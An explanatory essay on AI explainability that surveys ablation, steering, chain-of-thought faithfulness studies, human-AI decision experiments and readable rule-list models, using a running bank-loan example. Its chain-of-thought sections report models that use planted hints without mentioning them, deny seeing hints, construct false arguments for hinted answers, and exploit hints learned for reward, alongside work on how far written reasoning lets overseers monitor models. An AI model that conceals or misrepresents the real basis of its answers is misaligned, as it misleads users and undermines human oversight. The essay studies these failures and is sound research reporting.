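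An engineer who ranks layers by the damage their removal causes will therefore underrate those with good backups. Ablation still gives some information, because the backups compensated only partly. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the layer that normally performs the computation or its backup should count as responsible for the answer. They studied whole layers of one model on one kind of question, so the 70 per cent figure may not apply elsewhere.

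### Why steering doesn't show what a model represents

Suppose the toy network has a third unit, C, which also switches the output on but is off for every real input. An engineer can turn the output on for any input by activating C, but C carries no information about the input and plays no part in the network's normal answers.

Steering a language model may work in the same way. Engineers can make a model refuse more requests by adding a direction to its activations, but that direction may be the model's own representation of harm, or it may trigger a pathway the model rarely uses. Korznikov and colleagues kept SAE directions near their random starting points, and those directions still edited facts well, so a successful edit is weak evidence that a direction has a particular meaning.

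To establish that the model represents harm in that direction, researchers would also need to show that activity along it rises and falls with the harmfulness of ordinary requests, and that the model's answers depend on this variation. A probe tests only the first of these conditions. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe can be very accurate even when steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour.

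Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over this problem. Critics warned that one patching method could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a model works. Its defenders replied that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the model. Both sides can be right because they wanted different things from an explanation.

### One right explanation or several useful ones?

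Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the assumptions under which their evidence would single out one explanation, or at least a small group of equivalent ones. Their example is a type of SAE trained on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. The method provably recovers both sentiment and topic, apart from their order and scale, if the two vary separately across the pairs, but it can't separate them if they always change together.

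Pragmatists accept any explanation that helps people predict or control a model, so they can accept several at once. Méloux and colleagues mention a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons* also takes a pragmatic view, but adds that when several explanations are equally good, researchers should report all of them.

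We can test both views with the bank's two income fields. Suppose the network accepts an applicant if either the income she reports or the income her employer reports is at least 35,000. The two figures agree in every test application. One engineer explains the decisions by the applicant's figure and another by the employer's, and both explanations predict every test decision correctly.

The bank then starts lending to self-employed people. They leave the employer's field blank, and the network treats the blank as zero. The engineer who relies on the employer's figure predicts that the network will refuse them all, but it accepts those with high incomes. Later, a well-paid employee leaves a zero off her own figure. The other engineer predicts a refusal, but the network accepts her because of her employer's figure.

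A theorist who assumed that the network uses only one of the two figures would have had to pick one, and would have been wrong about one of these groups. It would have been more useful to assume that the figures vary separately, even though they don't in the bank's records. By checking that assumption, the bank could have learned that its records couldn't show which figure the network uses. It could then have run the network on forms with conflicting figures and found that either figure is enough.

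A pragmatist could fairly call both explanations useful before the change, since both correctly imply, for example, that a real pay rise to 35,000 would get an employee accepted. But their past success gives the bank no reason to prefer one for self-employed applicants. If the bank had kept both, staff could have checked every application on which the two explanations conflicted. This would have caught the well-paid self-employed applicants and the missing zero, but not cases where both explanations were wrong in the same way.

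An explanation doesn't have to be unique if the bank uses it only for the kinds of application it has tested. For new kinds, the theorists have the better case, that the bank should look for conflicting explanations before relying on one. This search is fairly easy with two income fields. For a large language model, nobody has a complete list of what to vary, and Méloux and colleagues warn that the constraints needed to single out one explanation may be unrealistic.

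## Does a language model's own account explain its answer?

A language model's own account is probably the explanation of its answers that most people see. They ask the model why it gave an answer, or they read the chain of thought that many models now write before answering. Few will ever patch the model's activations to find out. Researchers rely on the model's account too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought in a model or dataset, and estimated that 244 of them also treated the chain as a way to make the model interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

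A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything before it. Reasoning written before an answer may therefore help to produce it, as when a conclusion depends on a sum worked out two paragraphs earlier, but a justification written after the answer can't have done so. Suppose a loan officer asks the bank's language model why it refused an applicant, and the model cites her debts. It generated that explanation from text that already included the refusal. The explanation may be correct, but this process doesn't guarantee that it is.

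*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that repeated runs can give different explanations. A bank that reruns an application to get the reasons may therefore explain a different decision from the one it first made.

### Planting a hint

Researchers usually test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that could change its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. They then count how often the model gives the hint as a reason in the cases where it switched to the hinted answer.

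Suppose she asks 100 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 40, and its accounts of 10 of those 40 answers cite the hint. The score is 10/40, or 25 per cent. She ignores the other 60 questions because the hint didn't visibly change the model's answers.

A model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so some answers would have changed without a hint. If 5 of the 40 switches were of this kind, and their accounts rightly left out the hint, the fairer score would be 10/35, or about 29 per cent. The tester can estimate how many switches were of this kind by asking the questions again with no hint.

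Turpin and colleagues (2023) started this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. These features shifted the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long explanation is not a sign of honesty. Chen and colleagues also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

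### Who marks the test

Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions. Scores ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for it, although the two studies used different prompts, model versions and marking methods.

The scoring method alone can make a large difference to how faithful a model's accounts appear. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of scoring the same 10,276 switched answers. Searching for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave a faithfulness score of 74.4 per cent. Passing the remaining cases to a panel of three language models raised it to 82.6 per cent. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the account treated the hint as a reason for the answer gave 69.7 per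 cent.

The methods disagreed most about hints from a professor, where the panel method gave 97.3 per cent and Claude 53.9 per cent. An account might mention that the professor favours B but give only chemistry as the reason for choosing it. The method also affected the rankings, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel method and seventh under Claude. A hint score therefore means little unless the marking method is known, and scores from different studies aren't directly comparable.

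Which text people read also matters. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched for hint-related keywords separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. Of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, 55.4 per cent had a keyword only in the reasoning, and 11.8 per cent had none in either text. None of the 819 final answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b contained a keyword. These figures are rough because the keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for other reasons. But if a product hides the reasoning, its users will see far fewer admissions than a researcher who reads it.

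### Omissions and inventions

An account can mention a hint that wasn't the cause. One of the five answers that would have switched anyway might come with an account that credits the professor, and the test would count that account as a success. Even a perfect score shows only that the accounts mention the factor the tester planted. They could still leave out everything else that affected the answers.

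An account that omits a hint isn't necessarily false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any short account of a large computation must leave things out, and that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete accounts as unfaithful. They took accounts that had failed the test, replaced each with three dots, and had the model answer again. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, so those accounts had contributed to the answers despite omitting the hint.

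The researchers also generated many accounts for each question. The chance that at least one of 16 accounts from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor hint was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that the model can report the hint but often leaves it out for brevity. That may be right, but someone who receives one account may still be unlikely to see the hint mentioned. If each account had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 would do so 89 per cent of the time. For hints hidden in metadata, generating more accounts made little difference.

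Some accounts are false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hint in the question, although they had demonstrably used it. Such a denial might persuade an auditor to stop looking for a hint, whereas she may keep looking if the account simply doesn't mention one.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, found another kind of invented explanation when they compared versions of one model, OLMo-3, from successive stages of training. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, wrote that it conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it was giving in. After the next stage, it followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight. The comparison covers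 only one model family and one set of questions. A refusal letter written this way would be hard to fault, because its argument might be good.

Planted hints in exam questions are also artificial. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the model received signs of the user's politics, as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. These signs appeared either in the user's message or in the results of a software tool. Among the answers that followed the user's leaning, the researchers counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

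All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came through a tool rather than the user's message. The latter gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. A second language model, used as a check, gave different absolute rates but the same pattern. The artificial test may therefore overstate how often models state this when they look up documents and customer records as they work, because it usually puts the hint explicitly in the user's message.

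### When a model has to write its reasoning down

In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to the pessimistic reading of these results in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. A model computes each token in a single pass through its layers, which limits how much it can work out before writing anything. One pass is enough to copy "the answer is B" from a hint. If using the hint takes a long calculation, the model has to spread the work over many tokens, and some of it should be visible in the text.

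METR tested whether models' written reasoning reveals their use of hints. It added hints to mathematics questions that each model had got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer meant that the model had used the hint. The 131 hints ranged from a plain label to puzzles that took several steps. In 21,272 runs where a model couldn't use the hint without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the steps for using it.

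That second condition makes the standard fairly generous. If the hint is "7 + 8 * 2", a model that claims to have seen 8 times 2 in a dream and then adds 7 would pass, because its reasoning includes all the arithmetic. When METR required the reasoning to mention the hint, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex hints. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to use the hints, which might have made them mention the hints more often. It tried other prompts designed to make models hide their reasoning, and reports that the results held up against these modest attempts.

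METR argues that developers mainly need to detect bad behaviour, and that they can do so from reasoning that isn't fully faithful. Its detector, a language model that read the question, the reasoning and the answer, caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a hint and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of the others. Such a detector is less useful when the behaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 used a hint, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

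Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, with evidence from Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and colleagues repeated their test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model followed simple hints more often than chance, often without mentioning them. With hard hints, unmentioned use fell close to chance for most models. For GPT-5.5, it was 38 percentage points above chance with simple hints and 5 points above with hard ones. The experiment can't show whether a model was unable to work out a hard hint silently or was just less likely to follow it.

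A hint that is hard for one model may be easy for another. On multiplication of large numbers, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that developers must determine for each model when it needs to write down its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this model's written reasoning is less reliable for monitoring than its predecessor's, and that auditors need methods beyond reading it.

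METR's reply is most persuasive for elaborate behaviour, such as an agent planning a fraud in many steps. It is less persuasive in the loan applicant's case, because marking her down for her postcode doesn't require a long calculation, so a model could easily do it without writing anything about it.

### Using an account to predict the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested justifications by asking whether they help an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of patients, employees and other people, and collected a yes-or-no answer and an explanation for each. Five other language models then predicted the answer to a similar case from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

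(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75 to 82 per cent, it has added 7 of the 25 points available, or 28 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent on this measure. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones, that gave the same answer. This suggests that a model's account can contain some information about its decision that an outsider's guess lacks.

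But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one imagined accident, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not actively intervene. It chose to make the car swerve when Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women.

Models do less well when asked what change would have reversed their decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) finds that they readily suggest changes that would work but are too large to be informative, and struggle to find smaller changes that would also work. For example, an applicant who earns 31,000 would learn little from being told that an income of 500,000 would have reversed the decision.

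Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models classify a text, edit it so that their own answer would change, and classify the edited version. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the models first had to say which words had mattered, their edits became smaller and more plausible, matching more closely the words that people had marked as important, but less faithful, because they changed the model's answer less often.

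### What the bank can claim

Without tests, the bank can claim only that its language model produced this account along with this decision. The account can still suggest what to test. If it gives her debt share as the reason for the refusal, staff can lower that figure, rerun the application several times, and see whether the refusals stop. If they do, the bank can say that the debt share made a difference in her case, though it can't yet rule out other factors.

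To find factors that influence a model's answer but are missing from its account, a test has to vary those factors. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated way to do this and applies it to hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The method looks for factors that change a model's decisions, corrects for the number of factors tested, and discards any mentioned in the model's reasoning. In the hiring task, it found some factors that changed the decisions but weren't mentioned in the reasoning.

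The bank could start by testing whether the branch affects decisions. It would first have to rerun 300 past applications unaltered to see how often decisions change anyway. Suppose it then changes only the branch on each application and no decision changes. If the branch affected 1 per cent of such decisions, the chance of seeing no change in 300 would be about 5 per cent, so the bank could be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. It would have to repeat both steps whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

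## Do explanations help people decide better?

Even if the bank's tests show that its explanations are faithful, only an experiment with people can show whether the explanations help loan officers decide better. The result depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### Liking, trusting, agreeing and being right

Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation or how helpful they find it. Trust is how willing they say they are to rely on the model. Researchers usually measure both with questionnaires. They can also test whether people can predict the model's output for a new case. Agreement is how often a person's final decision matches the model's advice, and accuracy is how often that decision is right.

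These outcomes can move in opposite directions. Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 old applications and has to say whether each borrower repaid. The model is right on 80. Without explanations, she overrules 10 of its correct answers and 12 of its wrong ones. With explanations, she overrules 4 of each. Since there are only two possible answers, overruling a wrong one always gives the right one, so her number of correct answers falls from 82 to 80.

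| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers she follows | 70 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers she follows | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 78% | 92% |
| Accuracy of her decisions | 82% | 80% |

The user's agreement with the model rose by 14 percentage points, and she would probably say that she trusts it more, but her decisions got slightly worse. She now follows 80 per cent of the model's wrong answers, up from 40 per cent, which is called overreliance. Her accuracy is the model's 80 per cent, minus the share of cases where she overrules a correct answer, plus the share where she overrules a wrong one. She therefore does better than the model only if she overrules more wrong answers than correct ones.

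The same explanations would look good in a study that left out the model's mistakes, because her accuracy rises from 87.5 to 95 per cent on the 80 applications that the model got right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has this limitation. Its researchers tested only cases where the advice was correct, and they acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

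Users' satisfaction with explanations can also be misleading. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe a document-matching experiment that stood in for assigning conference papers to reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, but the group shown highlights made significantly worse decisions than the group shown only the model's scores.

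### When the advice is wrong

People can understand a model better and still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. The researchers varied how many features the model used and whether participants could see how it worked, but kept its predictions the same.

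Participants who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. Those who could see how the model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, since people busy reading a model's numbers may pay less attention to what is unusual about the flat they are pricing.

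In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations safeguard against biased medical advice. They gave clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to diagnose pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received AI predictions with explanations based on the X-rays, and 231 received predictions alone.

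The clinicians were right about 73 per cent of the time without AI help, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by about 11 points without explanations and about 9 points with them, a difference that was not significant, according to Healthcare Dive. Jabbour pointed out that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows where the model found evidence, but the doctor still has to work out what that evidence is and whether it supports the diagnosis.

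People with technical training have this difficulty too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The study examined how people understood the tools, so we can't tell from it how much worse the final models became.

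### How much explanations add on average

Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, so several researchers have pooled them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories. People given AI advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.09 higher than people given the same kind of advice without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, advice with explanations would add about five correct decisions in 100 compared with no help, while including explanations with the advice would add less than one compared with advice alone.

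A developer who compares people using a model and its explanations with people using no model can credit the explanations with a gain that came mostly from the predictions.

The extra gain was also smaller in better studies. It was 0.28 standard deviations in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those with unclear randomisation, but 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not distinguishable from zero. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples. The average gain of 0.09 combines mixed results, and a few unusual ones account for much of the variation, so it doesn't predict the gain at any particular hospital or bank.

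Medical results are similarly mixed. A 2026 review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that compared performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. This count ignores the size of each study, but it gives no sign that doctors benefit more consistently than other users.

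Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) set a higher standard in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* by asking whether a person working with an AI system does better than either would alone. Across 74 studies, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two, by about 0.23 standard deviations. It tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. Explanations didn't account for the differences between studies.

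In the loan example, suppose the officer would be right on 75 applications without help. With plain advice she gets 82 right, which would pass this test because it beats both 75 and the model's 80. With explanations she only matches the model, so the bank could have used the model alone and saved her time.

### Three tests with doctors

Some medical trials do report gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half melanomas and half ordinary moles. They first saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation. In a second phase, they saw the same images with explanations, which named a visual sign that dermatologists use and marked where it appeared. Average accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.7 per cent.

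The gain is statistically significant but amounts to less than half an extra image diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 of them, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. They all worked without the explanations before working with them, so practice or closer attention may have contributed. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors seldom remember medical images well enough for the order to matter. They may be right, but randomising it would have removed the doubt.

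*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a smaller gain in a test with 35 neurosurgeons. AI predictions raised their accuracy on brain scans from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, but the further gain was not significant.

The largest of these gains comes from written reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked unaided. The other three saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than the unaided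 group and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The confidence interval for the second difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

The radiologists who saw the reasoning also got more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80 per cent of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. The radiologists' accuracy was 94.0 per cent with the reasoning and 89.6 per cent with the plain diagnosis, but the reasoning had no significant effect. This check leaves out many cases where help could have mattered, and radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better in a statistical model that adjusted for the quality of the advice. The explanation itself may have helped, but probably by less than 7.2 points.

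Spitzer and colleagues compared radiologists who saw GPT-4's advice as a list of five diagnoses, a plain diagnosis, or a diagnosis with reasoning. They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the first diagnosis on the list 80 per cent of the time, the diagnosis with reasoning 30 per cent of the time, and the plain diagnosis 31 per cent of the time. The reasoning therefore gave radiologists no visible advantage over the plain diagnosis in rejecting wrong advice.

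The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation, radiologists followed it in 94 per cent of answers if they saw the version with reasoning, and in 81 per cent if they saw the plain version. Accepting a correct diagnosis is good for the patient, but faulty reasoning should have made the radiologists more hesitant if they were checking it closely. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so none of the formats would pass Vaccaro and colleagues' test.

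### Finding faults and learning chess

Explanations may be more useful to people who want to examine a model than to people who want its advice. For their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues built a deliberately bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its predictions to 27 students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten trusted the model at first. After they saw LIME's explanations, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

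Adebayo and colleagues warn in a 2022 paper that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a misleading cue that the user doesn't already suspect, though some cues, such as snow, are easy to recognise once a heat map highlights them. ACM Queue gives the example of a model that might recognise tennis rackets by the people holding them. A developer who suspects this can test the model with pictures of rackets lying on the ground.

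Experts can also learn from a model. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the internal activations of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. They looked for concepts that were uncommon in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions. All four did better on the new positions they tried afterwards.

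With only four players, some of the improvement could be due to practice or to differences in difficulty. But overreliance can't account for it, because the players had to apply what they had learned to new positions without AlphaZero's advice. This makes the study a better test of learning than most experiments with AI advice, where a person can score well by agreeing with the AI. It is weaker evidence that the concepts were faithful to AlphaZero's reasoning, since a useful chess lesson needn't describe how the program chose its moves.

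Explanations may also help people recognise the limits of their own ability. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions in their field and could hand any case over to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's general logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes a similar benefit for members of the public reading radiology reports. On some tasks where both the reader and the AI had been wrong, readers switched to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's mistake.

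### What separates the successes from the failures

An explanation can improve a decision only if it gives the user information she lacks or changes how she uses what she has. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments on this basis. Explanations reliably improved decisions when people tried to detect deceptive text. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, a task in which most readers can already recognise a word like "awful" as a bad sign. The re-analysis found that these explanations gave people little useful information they didn't already have.

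An explanation can also raise accuracy without helping people recognise the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 loan decisions right, and a loan officer who can't tell which are wrong overrules 20 at random. On average, 16 of those 20 were correct and four were wrong, so she ends up with 68 right. If a persuasive but empty explanation led her to overrule only five at random, she would average 77. Something similar could happen when people try to spot deceptive text. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that in one study of fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51.1 per cent of the time. People who do little better than chance will usually gain from agreeing with a more accurate model, even if the explanation that persuades them is empty.

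Whether the user can check the explanation also seems to matter. Chen and Talwalkar describe a collaboration with Feedzai, a financial fraud detection company, whose analysts reviewed online purchases with either a model's score alone or the score plus an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. None of the explanations improved their decisions. An analyst who learns that the amount spent raised a fraud score still has to find out whether the customer made the purchase.

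In the document-matching experiment, the researchers also tried highlighting similar passages in the two documents. People who saw these highlights did better than those who saw only the scores and those who saw model explanations. They could compare the passages directly, without trusting any account of the model. The highlights didn't explain the model, so their success is evidence for giving people relevant information about the case.

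Another possible difference is whether people find out when they were wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed the 74 studies from Vaccaro's review. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only ten studies included groups that received this feedback.

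When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Feedback plausibly helps because a user who learns the right answer after each case can discover which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. But only 24 of the 172 results with explanations also had feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. Berger and colleagues write that explanations help only when people can learn from feedback, but this comparison can't establish that. They also call their re-analysis "by no means definitive".

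The evidence on whether expertise helps people use explanations is less consistent. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites an experiment on predicting reoffending, in which displays of each feature's contribution worked best for people who knew something about the subject. Chanda and colleagues found no link between dermatologists' years of experience and how much they benefited from explanations. Many of the data scientists in Kaur's study misread the charts, although they were experts in machine learning. Users may need both knowledge of the subject and the separate skill of reading the explanation.

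Time pressure could remove much of the benefit of explanations. GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, three times the length of its plain output, and the radiologists in Spitzer's trial had no time limit. In the melanoma study, dermatologists' eyes stopped at more points on the screen when they had explanations, which suggests extra effort. Neither trial compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so the results don't show how much a busy radiologist would read or benefit.

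It may sometimes be better not to show people the AI's advice before they decide. *Beyond AI advice* examined a method that combines independent human and AI judgements, and found it more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. In one study of dermatologists, adding explanations to the advice did not help, while combining independent judgements raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The method did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where the human judgements were little better than guesses.

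The bank could try this by having loan officers record their own decisions before they see the model's. Giving them useful feedback would be harder, because the bank may wait years to learn whether an accepted applicant repays, and it never learns whether a refused one would have. Officers could practise on old loans with known outcomes, but the bank had accepted all of those borrowers. The officers would therefore get the least practice with applicants like the one who earns 31,000, whom the bank could wrongly refuse without ever finding out.

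## Would models that are readable by design solve the problem?

If the bank could read its lending model, its loan officers wouldn't need a separate explanation that might be wrong. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models of this kind. A black box here is a model that people can't read because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

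1. An explanation that agreed with a black box on every input would be an equivalent model, and people could use it instead of the original.
2. Any other post hoc explanation is therefore wrong for some inputs.
3. In a high-stakes decision, people can't rely on an explanation that may be wrong in the case before them.
4. A readable model of about the same accuracy usually exists.
5. High-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models.

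The second premise is true of explanations that try to imitate the whole model, but not of narrower claims. The auditors' claim about raising the income entry by 4,000 can be true of the network without reproducing it, and they can check it for a single applicant by rerunning her form with that change. Rudin answers that such explanations still don't help people combine a score with facts the model never received. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission at once in a readable model.

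That is a good reason to prefer a readable model when it costs nothing, so much depends on the fourth premise.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
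- Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested lists like this on the records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. They built a list from nine-tenths of the records, tested it on the remaining tenth, and did this ten times with a different tenth each time. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, a difference much smaller than the variation between tests. Neither did very well, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right 54 per cent of the time.

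This comparison is better evidence about COMPAS than about complex models in general, because experts designed COMPAS around a survey, and Rudin thinks it would count as readable if its owner published it. The stronger evidence for her fourth premise is that the lists also matched random forests. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar results for other readable models on data from Florida and Kentucky.

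A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of its forms will contain an error, compared with 3 per cent for a list that needs only age, sex and previous offences.

Being readable doesn't make the list fair. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. But anyone who reads the list can see a likely reason, which is that it relies on youth and past offences. The black defendants in these records tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for the white defendants.

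### How to build one

Older software built rule lists and decision trees one step at a time, taking whichever condition helped most at that point. Rudin says the result might have 200 conditions where five would do. Angelino and colleagues' program, CORELS, instead looks for the list *f* with the lowest value of

(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*)

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. Angelino and colleagues set it at 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least half a per cent of the training cases, or about 31 people out of 6,217. Programs that build sparse trees can use the same formula, counting the tree's end points instead of rules.

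Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS discards many at once. The first rule that applies to a person determines the prediction, so later rules can't correct its mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has a total of 0.35, and one pair of opening rules already gets 34.5 per cent of people wrong. Two rules add 0.01 to the total, so every list that starts with this pair will total at least 0.355, and CORELS can ignore them all. It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves it is the best within about ten minutes. The proof covers only the training data, so another list may do better on new cases.

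An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

score = *b* + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt share) + …

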